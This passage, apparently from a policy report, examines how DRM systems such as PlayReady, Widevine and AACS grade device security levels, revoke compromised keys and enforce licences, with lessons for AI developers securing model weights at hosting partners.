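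This is a particular concern for PlayReady. Even if a chip supplier completes every row of its checklist correctly, a device maker can still connect the chip to the rest of the television insecurely. The device maker's own assessment is the stage most likely to reveal such a mistake, but the device maker doesn't have to show it to anyone else.

The payment-terminal study does not show that certification is useless. It covered two models and had no uncertified terminals for comparison, so its results don't show how many faults the evaluators had already found and removed. Certification also makes manufacturers document their designs and fix the failures that tests detect. Outsiders have little basis for judging how often DRM testing leads to such fixes, because AACS LA treats arbitrations over failed tests as confidential, and device makers that assess themselves for PlayReady can keep all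 their results private.

A more general problem is that licensees pay for certification through AACS LA's administrative and test fees, and manufacturers can choose any laboratory in the directory. A laboratory known for failing products risks losing customers to one that passes them. Drimer and his colleagues identified similar incentives as a cause of weak certification for payment terminals.

An experiment in another industry suggests that changing how inspectors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study of environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were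 typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Emissions are easier to remeasure than resistance to attack, so the improvement might be smaller in computer security. But the remedy would suit a developer with a few hosting partners better than a DRM licensor with thousands of products to test. The developer could choose and pay the assessors itself and have a second team repeat part of their work at each site. It would also have little reason to offer a safe harbour in return for a pass. Film studios gave up claims over tested features when they accepted a safe harbour, and a developer that did the same could have no claim if a whole model were stolen.

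## Security levels and the content each one unlocks

Which versions of a film a certified device can receive depends on its security level. Studios want to reach people with cheap phones and old laptops without trusting those devices with the best copies. Licensors therefore define a few security levels, manufacturers build each product to one of them, and streaming services set a minimum level for each version of a film.

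### What each level requires

Microsoft defines three levels for PlayReady. SL150 is for products in development or testing. Any implementation qualifies, nothing protects the keys, and Microsoft considers the level unsuitable for commercial content. SL2000 is the standard commercial level. Makers of SL2000 products must harden them against attack but may do so in software alone, so an application on an ordinary laptop can qualify. SL3000 is open only to devices, not applications, and adds the trusted execution environment (TEE) requirements in Microsoft's checklist.

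Microsoft treats software-based PlayReady as sufficient for high definition (HD, 720 or 1,080 lines). A service can reserve ultra-high definition (UHD or 4K, 2,160 lines) for SL3000 devices, and can also offer those devices a different catalogue, such as one with theatrical releases.

Widevine numbers its levels the other way round, so L1 is the strictest. According to Rafi and colleagues, an L1 device decrypts and processes the video entirely inside the TEE. An L2 device decrypts inside the TEE but passes the decrypted video to a decoder outside it. L3 uses only software and is for devices without a TEE. L2 matters little on phones because Android does not offer it, according to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022). ExpressPlay's *Google Widevine DRM*, a vendor's guide, lists both L2 and L3 as limited to standard definition (SD).

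Sources differ on whether L3 devices can receive HD. *Exploring Widevine* describes HD as supported only at L1. Google's *How to determine if Android device is security Level 1* lists an older Android client's status code for L3 devices, which ends in "SD_ONLY". But the default settings in NAGRA's *Content Usage Rules for OTT*, the manual for a commercial licence server, allow HD on L3 and SL2000 devices and require L1 or SL3000 only for UHD. In current systems, then, services seem to choose whether to limit L3 devices to SD.

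A phone can also lose its security level after sale. ASUS warns customers that unlocking a phone, which lets them replace its operating system, may limit it to Widevine L3 from then on. A phone that drops to L3 still works but can't play HD video from services that require L1.

### How the server decides

When someone presses play, the PlayReady software on the device sends the licence server a request that identifies the film and includes a copy of the product's certificate, with its security level. With Widevine, the device reaches the licence service only through a proxy server that the streaming company operates. According to Google, the proxy validates the request and adds the company's business rules before forwarding it. The streaming company therefore decides what each device gets, even when Google's computers issue the licence.

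The server then compares the device's level with the minimum for each key. According to Axinom's *Content Key Usage Policies*, the documentation for another commercial licence server, the server leaves a key out of the licence if the key's minimum is higher than the device's level. If no keys are left, it refuses to issue a licence.

The reply contains the permitted keys and the conditions for using them. According to Microsoft's *License and Policies*, each PlayReady licence holds exactly one content key, but a reply can contain several licences. Google's service tailors each Widevine licence to the device that requested it, so an owner should gain nothing by copying a television's licence to a phone.

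PlayReady adds a further check on the device. Every licence carries a minimum security level, and a player with a lower level must refuse to use the licence. An altered player might skip that check, so the server's decision to withhold a key matters more.

### One film on three devices

Suppose a service encrypts the SD, HD and UHD versions of a film with three different keys. It releases the SD key to PlayReady devices at SL2000 or above and Widevine devices at L3 or above. The HD key requires at least SL2000 or L1, and the UHD key requires SL3000 or L1. An older phone, a new television and a browser on an ordinary laptop then request the film.

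| Device | Security level | SD key | HD key | UHD key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser on a laptop | PlayReady SL2000 | Released | Released | Withheld |
| Older phone | Widevine L3 | Released | Withheld | Withheld |
| Television | PlayReady SL3000 | Released | Released | Released |

The laptop's level meets the minimum for HD but is below the 3000 needed for UHD, so the server sends it two keys. The phone gets only one. Both devices protect the film in software, but only the laptop gets HD because the service sets different minimum levels for the two DRM systems. There is some basis for this difference, since Microsoft accepts software protection for HD, while some large services require L1 before they send HD to an Android phone.

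Under NAGRA's default settings, the phone would also receive the HD key. Axinom's default minimums are SL2000 for PlayReady and the lowest software grade for Widevine, so a service that created three keys and kept those defaults would send all three to every device in the table. Axinom's *Security* therefore tells services to specify a higher level for each key that needs one.

Withholding a key protects content much better than relying on the player to follow restrictions. The phone's owner can probably download the encrypted UHD file, and may take full control of the phone, but cannot extract a key the server never sent. If the server had sent all three keys with an instruction to use only the SD one, a single altered player could open all three versions.

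After a key arrives, services still have to rely on the device to follow instructions. A PlayReady licence can require the television to encrypt its HDMI output with HDCP or block that output, for instance, and a rental licence can set an expiry date that the player has to check against a trusted clock. The server cannot enforce either rule. The television in the example therefore has to be robust, because the studio depends on how it behaves once it holds the UHD key.

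Graded access also fails if the SD and UHD files share a key, because the phone's SD licence would then unlock the UHD file too. The service therefore has to divide the film into separate files with separate keys before any device requests it.

### Who sets the bar

Licensors define the levels, but studios and services decide what each level receives. Studios can make a level a condition of supplying their films, and services then enter it in their licence servers. Axinom's settings for FairPlay, Apple's DRM system, show the studios' influence: the documentation describes FairPlay's higher tier as sufficient for "studio-mandated 4K / HDR playback". (HDR, high dynamic range, gives a picture more contrast and colour.)

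Version 1.2 of the studios' Specification for Enhanced Content Protection (MovieLabs, 2018) has many requirements similar to those of SL3000, including a hardware-isolated environment for keys and a protected path for video from decryption to the output. But it covers the whole distribution system, including servers and the people who run them, while a device maker's licence mostly covers the product.

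Some of the additional requirements are meant to stop one successful attack from working everywhere. If someone breaks the protection on one film, breaking the next must take additional work, and MovieLabs specifies that using different content keys is not enough. Security software must also vary between platforms and between versions, so an attack on one is unlikely to work on another. The system must let a studio hold back keys until the release date, so a file that leaks early stays unreadable.

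MovieLabs also plans for successful attacks. It asks for a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the picture that helps investigators trace a pirated copy to its source. The mark must survive re-recording and collusion between pirates, and the system must insert it even if someone has compromised the device and its secrets. The security provider must actively watch for breaches, and companies must have agreements in place to replace compromised software quickly.

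The specification calls for certification by "a combination of 3rd parties and trusted implementers". This is stricter than PlayReady, which lets a maker assess its own product, although manufacturers could still take part as "trusted implementers". MovieLabs wants outsiders to test the robustness of watermarks in every case, and strict limits on how many devices can decrypt commercial films before certification is complete.

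The MovieLabs practices bind no one until a studio puts them in a contract. Each studio decides which practices to require and in which situations, with the drawback that two studios can demand different things of the same television. When the first version appeared, Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) said it was far from detailed enough to build from. It also noted that licensing authorities could take years to finish a detailed specification, which might be obsolete by then. A looser document is easier to update. Version 1.3 (MovieLabs, 2021) addressed devices that no longer receive security updates and debugging interfaces left open in finished products, and version 1.4 (MovieLabs, 2024) added guidance for service operators.

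Services can require their own approval in addition to a security level. Netflix requires Widevine L1 for HD on Android and limits L3 devices to SD. It also publishes lists of the phones, tablets and chips that can play HD, with separate lists of models for two HDR formats. An approved chip is not always enough, since Netflix marks two Huawei-designed processors as suitable only in "select models". Gadget Hacks' *Netflix Caps Video Quality Based on Your Phone's Widevine DRM Level* reports that a phone Netflix has not approved gets less than HD even if it supports Widevine. The lists probably reflect compatibility and picture quality as well as security, but they leave approval to Netflix rather than to Google or the phone maker.

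Such decisions put pressure on manufacturers. XDA Developers' *Some Flagship Android Phones Don't Support Netflix/Amazon Prime Video in HD* described expensive phones whose owners could not watch HD because the makers had not provided L1. A customer who sees a blurred film on a new phone is likely to complain to the manufacturer or buy another brand next time. The studio gets better security in later models without suing anyone.

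### How far the level can be trusted

Under Microsoft's definition, a higher level means that the client "has claimed to be" more robust. A server can check that a certificate is genuine and read the level in it, but it cannot test the television, and the manufacturer may have been the only one to assess it. If the manufacturer made a mistake, the server will send the UHD key to a weak device without detecting the problem.

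The PlayReady level is also fixed during development, but researchers and pirates may find flaws years later. Newer Widevine settings partly address this. Axinom lets services set a maximum "vulnerability level", from none to critical, and refuse devices above it. Services can also refuse devices that Widevine has not validated, or accept only those with an audit trail showing they meet the security requirements. Both restrictions are off by default, so a service that never changes the settings will keep serving a device with a critical flaw. NAGRA has also added the vulnerability setting but has not yet given it default values.

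An AI developer could improve on this by using remote attestation to refuse a key to any partner whose server runs a version with a known flaw.

### Why services keep low levels open

Every increase in the minimum security level excludes some paying customers. Microsoft's *Security Levels*, part of the documentation for an older DRM system, says content owners could require a low level and reach a wide market, or require a high level and restrict playback to very secure players.

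Disney+ seems to have tried the stricter option in 2019. Neowin's *Disney+ doesn't work on Linux yet due to tightened Digital Rights Management* reported that the developer Hans de Goede tested the service before its official launch and found that it required Widevine L1, which Linux browsers could not provide. Some Android devices could not meet the requirement either. Affected users got an error message instead of a lower-quality picture. By early December, Disney had lowered the requirement and the Linux browsers worked, according to Slashdot's *Linux Users Can Now Use Disney+ After DRM Fix* (2019). Disney's reasons are not public, but it is hard to see a security benefit in the change, and it clearly let more people watch.

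A service can reach more viewers without lowering its security requirements by waiting for more devices to meet them. Netflix kept its hardware requirements when it extended 4K to many more people through Chrome. In 2022, most browsers could play Netflix only at 720p, according to The Next Web (2022). Netflix later allowed 1080p in Chrome on Windows, while Microsoft's Edge could already play 4K. In August 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported that Chrome could play 4K too, but only on Windows 11 with a supported processor or graphics chip and a display that supports HDCP 2.2. 9to5Google added that Chromebooks qualified, while Macs running Chrome, Linux computers and Windows 10 machines did not.

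Older machines rarely lose access completely. Netflix, for example, still streams SD to computers running Windows 7, 8 or 8.1. Cutting them off would protect the SD copy somewhat better, but it would also shut out subscribers who have done nothing wrong.

### What a breach costs at each level

Studios can tolerate weak devices because those devices hold only low-resolution copies. NAGRA's manual lists SD at 720 by 576 pixels and UHD at 3,840 by 2,160, which is 20 times as many pixels. If someone extracts the key from the older phone in the example, the studio loses a copy with one-twentieth as many pixels as its best one. A pirate who wants the UHD version still has to break into a device at the highest security level.

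The service's settings determine how tightly losses are capped. Under NAGRA's defaults, the same phone would hold the key to a 1,080-line HD version, which has a quarter of UHD's pixels but would satisfy many viewers. Even an SD copy contains the whole film. Grading therefore protects the premium people pay for a better picture more than it protects the film itself. A studio that cannot accept any leak, as with a film still in cinemas, has to exclude the lower levels entirely.

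Grading devices also does little against a breach at the highest security level. MovieLabs regards pirated copies on the day of release as the hardest threat to prevent, because they need only "a single skilled adversary with a single compromised platform" and one upload. One insecure model that receives the same UHD key as millions of secure televisions is enough to expose the content. Services can limit this risk by approving fewer models for UHD, but they lose viewers with each model they exclude.

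An AI developer could withhold a decryption key from a poorly protected partner in the same way, but it would have more trouble finding a suitable substitute. A studio can send a less secure device a lower-resolution copy of the same film, whereas a developer would probably have to supply a less capable model.

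## Revocation: cutting off a compromised product

Once someone has extracted a product's keys, the licensor can only stop those keys from opening anything further. The value of doing so depends on how quickly the licensor acts and how many paying customers own a product with the same keys.

### How a new disc excludes one player

The media key block on a Blu-ray disc must let every approved player calculate the same media key while shutting out the few that have been revoked. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) describes a large tree of keys in which each player occupies one leaf. A player can use the device keys it receives at manufacture to calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the root. It therefore can't calculate its own leaf key, though all the other players can.

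Suppose there are only eight players, and someone publishes the device keys of player 3. AACS LA encrypts the media key for future discs with player 3's leaf key. The other seven players can calculate that leaf key and play the discs, but player 3 cannot, and neither can a copying program that uses its device keys. If player 4's keys leak as well, AACS LA uses the key one step up the tree, where the branches of players 3 and 4 meet, because neither player can calculate it.

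If the second leak comes from player 6, no single key in the main tree excludes just the two compromised players. For such cases, players 1 to 4 share a separate set of keys for their half of the tree, and players 5 to 8 share another for theirs. AACS LA encrypts the media key once with player 3's leaf key from the first set and once with player 6's leaf key from the second.

The real tree has room for about two billion players. Disc space hardly limits how many of them can be revoked. The block needs an average of 1.28 16-byte encryptions per revoked player, so revoking 10,000 players would require only about 200 kilobytes of encrypted keys.

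Revocation does not protect discs already sold. They keep their old block, so a leaked key still opens all of them. Similarly, cutting off a hosting partner would not erase a copy of the model weights that had already left its data centre. Computers are a partial exception, because a licensed disc drive keeps its own updatable list of revoked player programs. A drive with a newer list may reject a revoked program even when the disc is old.

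### Refusing a device online

A streaming service can cut off a compromised device without waiting for new discs. Microsoft issues the certificates that identify PlayReady devices and reserves the right to revoke them when necessary to keep the system secure (*PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*). According to Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*, the company adds a compromised device to a list that licence servers download periodically, and the servers then deny the device further licences. Because the device normally needs a licence for each film, the service can block it from the whole catalogue, including films released years ago.

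Online revocation has gaps too. A server that has not yet downloaded the latest revocation list will still accept a revoked device. Refusing new licences doesn't cancel those the device already holds, such as licences for films stored for offline viewing. Apple's FairPlay has a stricter option, which Rafi and colleagues describe as a "secure lease", that stops playback if the app doesn't keep renewing the lease. Revoking a device also doesn't protect a film whose content key someone has already extracted, because anyone with that key can decrypt the file without contacting the server.

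Server operators also have to keep their software up to date. The release notes in Axinom's *PlayReady API* show that the company installed a Microsoft security update on 2 December 2024, more than five weeks after the update's date of 26 October. Until July 2025, Axinom's server returned an error when a revoked device made a request, instead of refusing it in an orderly way. The notes don't suggest that revoked devices received keys, but they show that even a specialist vendor may need time to handle revocation properly.

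### The AACS timetable

The AACS licence calls revocation "Expiration" and allows it only on specific grounds. AACS LA may revoke a key that someone has published, stolen, lost or extracted, or one that turns up in several devices when it should be unique. It may also revoke a key if someone has used a player to extract or distribute secret keys, if a shipment of components goes missing, or if the manufacturer agrees. The US National Security Agency, a court or another competent authority can order a revocation, in which case AACS LA does not have to consult the manufacturer. A breach of the agreement is not a sufficient ground by itself. If a manufacturer breaks the rules without endangering a key, AACS LA has to use other remedies, such as damages.

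Suppose a studio finds a player's unique keys on a website and sends AACS LA a sworn statement, and AACS LA notifies the manufacturer on 1 March. The manufacturer has 15 days to consent or object. If it objects, the case goes to arbitration, which has a target of one month. The rules are much the same as for a failed certification test, except that the party seeking revocation has the burden of proof. If that party wins, AACS LA promptly sends out the information that revokes the keys. Publishers must wait 30 days from the decision before they sell discs with the new block, so those discs could go on sale around 15 May, 75 days after the notice.

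The 30-day hold applies only to the new discs. Shops can presumably keep selling discs with the old block, and the leaked keys still open those discs. The hold is probably meant to give the manufacturer time to update its players before customers buy discs that those players can't play.

The figures below assume that the manufacturer uses its full response time, that arbitration takes 30 days, and that AACS LA acts as soon as it is allowed to. Other cases can be much shorter or longer.

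| Case | Calculation in days | New discs can go on sale after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer consents | 15 | 15 days |
| Manufacturer ignores two notices | 15 + 10 | 25 days |
| Manufacturer objects | 15 + 30 + 30 | 75 days |
| Manufacturer objects, and exposure is only imminent | 10 + 15 + 30 + 30 | 85 days |
| Manufacturer consents and proposes a fix | 15 + up to 90 | Up to 105 days |
| Manufacturer objects, and several players share the key | 15 + 30 + 60 + 30 | 135 days |

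The extra 10 days for an imminent exposure give the manufacturer advance notice and time to try to refute AACS LA's evidence. AACS LA can claim imminent exposure if someone has demonstrated a working attack and others will probably use it soon, or if the manufacturer has mishandled its keys. If the manufacturer contests a claim about a working attack, the arbitrator must also find that the weakness breaks the compliance rules. So if the manufacturer followed the rules, AACS LA may be unable to revoke a vulnerable player's keys until they leak.

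A manufacturer that consents to revocation can request the 90-day extension if it has a workable way to repair players already in people's homes, and AACS LA decides whether to grant it. The extension gives manufacturers a reason not to contest a justified revocation, but it leaves the leaked key working for longer.

Shared keys have special rules because revoking one can affect every player that contains it. AACS LA revokes them automatically in the first scheduled block at least 17 months after it delivered them, even if no one has attacked a player. If a leak forces AACS LA to revoke a key sooner, the manufacturer has 90 days to try to replace it in "a substantial majority" of the affected players. AACS LA delays the new block by 60 days and then holds back sales of the new discs for another 30, so they can go on sale when the manufacturer's 90 days end. With a further 90-day extension,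 a contested case could take 225 days.

The manufacturer also has 10 days after receiving the new block to certify that the block stops its affected products from decrypting AACS content. Unless it can show that the keys did not leak from its products, it usually has to pay an approved expert to investigate, and one of its officers must certify that the products comply or that it will correct them. AACS LA can stop supplying new keys to a manufacturer that misses the deadlines for these steps or fails to answer the first notice, so ignoring a notice to gain time is risky.

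### The player keys of 2007

The first big test of AACS came in early 2007, when device keys from a player appeared on the internet. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due to go on sale about three months later. The licence in force at the time required AACS LA to give manufacturers 90 days' notice so that they could update their players. Customers who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys did not work on them.

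SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its program to copy the discs before their official release date. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others. AACS LA could find out which player the key came from by examining the program, but then had to wait another 90 days before revoking that key.

The revocation worked as designed, and anyone who relied only on the published keys could not copy the new discs. But SlySoft's customers hardly noticed an interruption. Princeton CITP pointed out that an attacker can collect keys from several players and release them one at a time, so each revocation prompts the next release. A shorter notice period would have helped only partly, because publishers also need at least several weeks to produce and ship discs.

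The 2022 agreement is faster for a unique key, but for a shared key the delay and the sales hold still total 90 days, on top of the time for notice and arbitration. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) put the worst financial damage from piracy in the first few weeks after a title's release. If a player's keys leak on the day a film comes out, an ordinary contested revocation will come too late to protect the film during those weeks, and its existing discs will stay exposed even after the revocation.

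### When a whole product line fails

Two years before the 2007 leak, Independent Security Evaluators wrote that revoking individual players works only if breaking a player is rare or expensive and the content owner knows which player to revoke. The first condition fails if one attack works on every player of the same model. The attacker can buy another player when AACS LA revokes the first, or publish instructions for everyone else. AACS LA can then keep revoking individual players indefinitely or revoke the entire model, including players that belong to people who have never copied a film. The evaluators thought revoking the entire model might be too expensive for studios and manufacturers.

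AACS LA may also be unable to identify the compromised player. It can look up a device key that pirates publish, but if they publish only the decrypted film, it has to work out which player the film came from. AACS LA proposed including several versions of certain segments of a film, each about a second long, and giving different players the keys to different versions. The combination of versions in a pirated copy would then show which player was used. The evaluators thought this was unlikely to succeed until a pirate had copied four to six films with the same player, and that a pirate could avoid detection at a reasonable cost by replacing the player regularly.

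The evaluators compared AACS alone with AACS plus SPDC, a system from Cryptography Research, and preferred the combination. SPDC lets a publisher put a small program on each disc, which the player runs before it shows the film. The program can recognise a vulnerable model and repair its software or ask for an authorisation code, so the studio need not cut off every owner of that model. The evaluators expected attackers to defeat each program eventually, but they saw an advantage in making attackers start again with every film.

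HDCP failed more completely. In September 2010, someone published its master key, the secret from which the licensor derives the device keys for every product, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone with the master key can calculate unlimited valid sets of device keys, so revoking individual sets was pointless. Revoking them all would have disabled the protected connections of every television and player that used the system. HDCP's second generation does not depend on the leaked key, but most older equipment could not switch to it.

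### Services that keep serving old phones

In streaming, Google may revoke a Widevine device that breaks its security rules, for instance because it no longer receives updates, but a service can ignore the revocation and send keys to the device anyway. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (*WideLeak*, 2022) tested how often this happens by trying to play films with ten streaming apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone. Its Widevine module was version 3.1.0, while the current version was 15.0.

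Disney+, HBO Max and Starz would not set up Widevine on the phone, so the researchers concluded that Google had revoked it. The other seven services still played films. Amazon Prime Video used a DRM module built into its own app, but Netflix, Hulu, myCanal, Showtime, OCS and Salto relied on the phone's old Widevine software, and the researchers obtained unprotected films from all six.

A sample of one phone and ten apps is too small to show how common the practice is across the industry, but it included Netflix, which had more than a billion installations. Patat and colleagues concluded that many services cared more about reaching customers than about applying Widevine's revocation rules. They also found that the services gave all their subscribers the same key for a given copy of a film. Someone who extracts a key from one outdated phone could therefore unlock that copy for people who don't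 own one.

The phone's L3 grade limited the damage. The best picture the researchers obtained was 960 by 540 pixels, one-sixteenth of UHD's pixel count. They still thought that deprecated phones created more risk than benefit and that services should follow the revocation rules strictly. Their security argument is strong, since nobody will repair the old software and an attack on it may work for years. A service that follows the rules loses some viewers, as it would with any higher minimum level, but the three services that refused the phone evidently accepted that.

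### Microsoft and the leaked PlayReady certificates

Microsoft has been slow to revoke PlayReady certificates, at least in the best-documented case. In 2022, Security Explorations, the laboratory that had found the weakness in Canal+'s set-top boxes, told Microsoft about a compromised certificate from one of them. According to the laboratory's account, reproduced in Bournemouth University CERT's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows* (2024), the manufacturer promised in November 2022 to deal with the problem, but by late March 2024 Microsoft had revoked nothing and the laboratory could still download films. Microsoft had reportedly explained that it revokes certificates "if a large amount of real-world piracy is occurring" or if content owners put it under strong pressure, and a researcher's proof that piracy was possible apparently did not meet either condition.

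Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, according to Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* (2024). The laboratory says it regained access to the Canal+ films within an hour. By then it had also compromised PlayReady on Windows, and Canal+'s licence server accepted a Windows computer's identity even though the service was meant for set-top boxes.

Revoking the Windows identities would be a much bigger step. Security Explorations estimates that there are hundreds of millions of them and reports that their certificates have no expiry date. It also reports that the field for a unique number contains only zeros, which could make it difficult for Microsoft to trace a leak to one computer or revoke that computer alone. The underlying weakness was still present in Windows 10 when regular support ended in October 2025. These are the laboratory's own claims, and it wanted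 Microsoft to pay for the Windows research, which Microsoft had not agreed to do. Even so, its result with Canal+ is a direct test of a revocation, and it is discouraging because cutting off one identity achieves little if the server accepts another that is just as compromised.

PlayReady material has also leaked to the public. In a notice dated 17 December 2024, Microsoft (2024) asked the code-sharing site GitHub, which it owns, to remove collections of files for SL2000, the standard commercial level, saying that the files were part of PlayReady and let people pirate protected films. In the summer of 2025, a GitHub account published certificates for both SL2000 and SL3000, the level that services require for their highest-quality copies. In August, Red Hot Cyber reported that the original source of the leak was unknown.

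Microsoft again sent a takedown notice. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported that GitHub removed the SL3000 certificates and two further copies of the collection, while the SL2000 certificates, which the notice did not mention, stayed online. Removing the files makes them harder to find, but only revocation stops a licence server from accepting a certificate that somebody has already downloaded. TorrentFreak did not report whether Microsoft had revoked any of the leaked certificates.

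Amazon instead suspended the Prime Video accounts of people who had used the compromised certificates. It evidently recognised at least some compromised identities, although Security Explorations had claimed that neither Microsoft nor the streaming services could detect them. Suspending an account affects the person who used the certificate but not other owners of the same device. However, it works only for a service that knows its customers, and a determined pirate can probably open another account.

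### Why licensors hesitate

Revocation mostly hurts people who have done nothing wrong, and the pirates may already have another key. New films won't play on a revoked player, so its owner has to install an update, if the manufacturer provides one, or buy another player. In 2007, a reader of the Princeton post quoted a slip of paper from Warner, found in a Blu-ray set of the BBC's *Planet Earth*. It warned buyers that their player might need new software "to ensure the best possible viewing experience" and did not mention keys or copying.

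Revoking every product with a known flaw would also disrupt the market. Rafi and colleagues counted 53 published vulnerability records for Widevine and PlayReady since 2014. Many flaws never lead to piracy, and an update can repair others, so a licensor has some reason to wait for evidence of harm, as Microsoft did. But that evidence may be films that are already on the internet.

The AACS rules give the manufacturer a hearing before a revocation, but not the owners of its players, who lose the use of something they paid for. Owners of players with shared keys could lose that use even if nobody has ever extracted a key from them, because somebody has to replace those keys before AACS LA's automatic deadline. If the manufacturer goes out of business first, its customers' players will stop playing new discs.

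## Breach and enforcement: what happened to licensees that broke the rules

Revoking a key protects later films but does little to punish the company that let the key leak. To make that company pay, or to stop it selling a faulty product, the licensor needs a claim that a court will enforce. AACS LA's contract sets out such claims at length and fixes most of the damages in advance, but the best-known disputes arose over HDCP and CSS, the older system for DVDs.

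### What a breach costs under the AACS licence

A manufacturer that signs with AACS LA agrees to pay liquidated damages if it breaches the contract. The contract fixes the amounts in advance because nobody could reliably calculate how much one insecure player had cost the film industry.

| Material breach | What the licensee owes |
|---|---|
| Making or distributing products that break the compliance or robustness rules and fail to protect AACS or its films | $8 million |
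| Supplying components that contain device keys to unauthorised buyers | $8 million |
| Breaking the confidentiality rules | $1 million |
| Failing to screen for the watermark in a film's soundtrack | $1 million for each player design |
| Most other material breaches | Actual damages, up to $8 million |

AACS LA counts "a series of substantially related events" as one breach. A manufacturer therefore owes $8 million whether it sells two million players with the same flaw ($4 a player) or 10,000 ($800 a player). The penalty is a serious threat to a small company but may be a tolerable risk for a large one. If AACS LA and several studios sue over the same events, the manufacturer pays only once.

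A licensee owes the $1 million for a confidentiality breach only if the breach has caused or is likely to cause commercially significant damage, or threatens the security of AACS. A licensee that reports its own breach on time does not owe this sum if security did not materially suffer. The same applies to an accidental breach by a company with a documented compliance programme. Both exceptions give licensees a reason to keep good records and admit mistakes early. Licensees are also not liable under the $8 million clause for product failures when the fault lies in AACS itself.

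### Thirty days to stop shipping

Few first offenders are likely to have to pay the $8 million, because AACS LA must first notify the manufacturer in writing and, in most cases, allow it 30 days to cure the breach. If the breach is a faulty product, the manufacturer cures it by stopping shipments as soon as commercially reasonable, and within the 30 days at the latest. Until then it may keep shipping at its normal rate. It does not have to recall or repair units it has already sold.

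Suppose a manufacturer has sold 300,000 players whose keys are too easy to extract, and AACS LA gives notice on 1 March. If the manufacturer ships another 20,000 in the ordinary course of business and stops on 31 March, it has cured the breach and owes no fixed damages, even though customers still have 320,000 players whose keys are as easy to extract as before.

If the cured breach later leads AACS LA to revoke keys, the manufacturer must pay the actual damages, including the costs of the revocation, any arbitration, the investigation, and replacement keys for other licensees. The agreement excludes indirect and consequential damages, which probably include studios' lost film sales.

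If the manufacturer is still shipping the player in April, it owes the $8 million. AACS LA halves this to $4 million if the breach leads to revocation and the manufacturer consents instead of going to arbitration, since a quick revocation limits the harm. AACS LA does not cap actual damages after a cured breach, so on a literal reading, a manufacturer that stopped shipping in time could owe more than one that did not.

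If a manufacturer repeatedly releases non-compliant products after earlier notices, AACS LA can terminate the licence and claim the fixed damages without giving it a chance to cure the latest breach, even if it cured every previous one. The same applies if a manufacturer repeatedly sends components to unauthorised buyers. The agreement does not state how many releases count as a pattern, so a manufacturer cannot be sure when it will lose the chance to cure.

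Termination may worry a large manufacturer more than the damages. A company that loses its licence for breach must promptly stop making and selling AACS products, and must return or destroy its unused keys within 30 days. It also doesn't get the 90 days to sell finished stock that companies get when their licences end for most other reasons.

The cure clause is generous because even a careful manufacturer can ship a flawed player, and few would sign a contract that charged them $8 million for every honest mistake. But the clause applies equally to a manufacturer that cut corners on purpose. That manufacturer faces almost no penalty for its first weak product if it stops when AACS LA complains, and AACS LA has to discover the weakness before it can complain.

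### Studios as enforcers

Studios that meet the agreement's conditions can sue a manufacturer as third-party beneficiaries, even though they never signed a contract with it. The studio must give the manufacturer the same notice and chance to fix the breach as AACS LA would. Other eligible studios then have 30 days to join the case or lose their right to sue over that breach. A studio can seek an injunction, the fixed damages or both, but it cannot terminate the licence.

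However, the studio can keep only enough of the damages to cover its legal costs. The rest goes to AACS LA for the benefit of all its licensees, for instance by lowering their fees. A studio whose film leaked through an insecure player therefore cannot recover its losses under the AACS agreement, and its reason to sue is to get the product off the market. To be compensated, it must rely on claims outside the contract that the agreement leaves open, such as copyright infringement or circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

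### Xing: one careless licensee

The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) acknowledged in its confidential specifications that the security of CSS depended on "the secrecy of its Keys and Algorithms", so every licensee had to protect the secrets it held. More than 300 companies eventually took a licence, as the federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel noted in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009).

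According to the usual account, the weak point was Xing, a small company whose software DVD player did not hide its key properly. In 1999 somebody extracted the key, and DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, appeared on the internet soon afterwards. *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*, a court declaration for DVD CCA, attaches the notes that came with two versions of DeCSS, dated 6 and 10 October 1999, and a file on CSS scrambling dated 25 October. More detailed material apparently followed the working program in less than three weeks.

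Xing's failure concerned robustness. Nobody seems to have accused it of wanting people to copy films, and its player presumably did what customers expected. There seems to be no public record of Xing paying a penalty, and even a large one would not have made the code secret again.

DVD CCA sued people who had republished DeCSS. At the association's request, the California Supreme Court reviewed the case, and on 25 August 2003 it reversed a lower court's decision (SCOCAL, *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, 2003). The ruling favored the association, but by then DeCSS had been available to download for nearly four years.

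The DVD business survived anyway. Patel put the studios' revenue from selling DVDs in 2007 at about $12.5 billion, eight years after DeCSS appeared. The figure suggests that most customers kept buying discs even though a free copying program existed, but it doesn't show that DeCSS did no harm, because sales have many causes. The later AACS penalty of $8 million equals less than six hours of that revenue.

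### Kaleidescape: a dispute about what the contract included

Kaleidescape took a CSS licence and built an expensive home entertainment system that copied DVDs to its own hard drives, so owners could watch a film without the disc. DVD CCA sued in December 2004, arguing that the licence required the disc to be in the machine during playback, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). The system could not distinguish a customer's own discs from rented or borrowed ones, so a customer could build a large library without buying any films.

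DVD CCA relied on a technical document called the General Specifications. Connected Magazine's *Kaleidescape loses DVD ripping appeal against DVD CCA* reported that Kaleidescape's main defence was that this document was never part of the contract. The licence did not refer to it by name, and DVD CCA supplied it only after Kaleidescape signed. Kaleidescape also presented evidence that its system complied with the document anyway.

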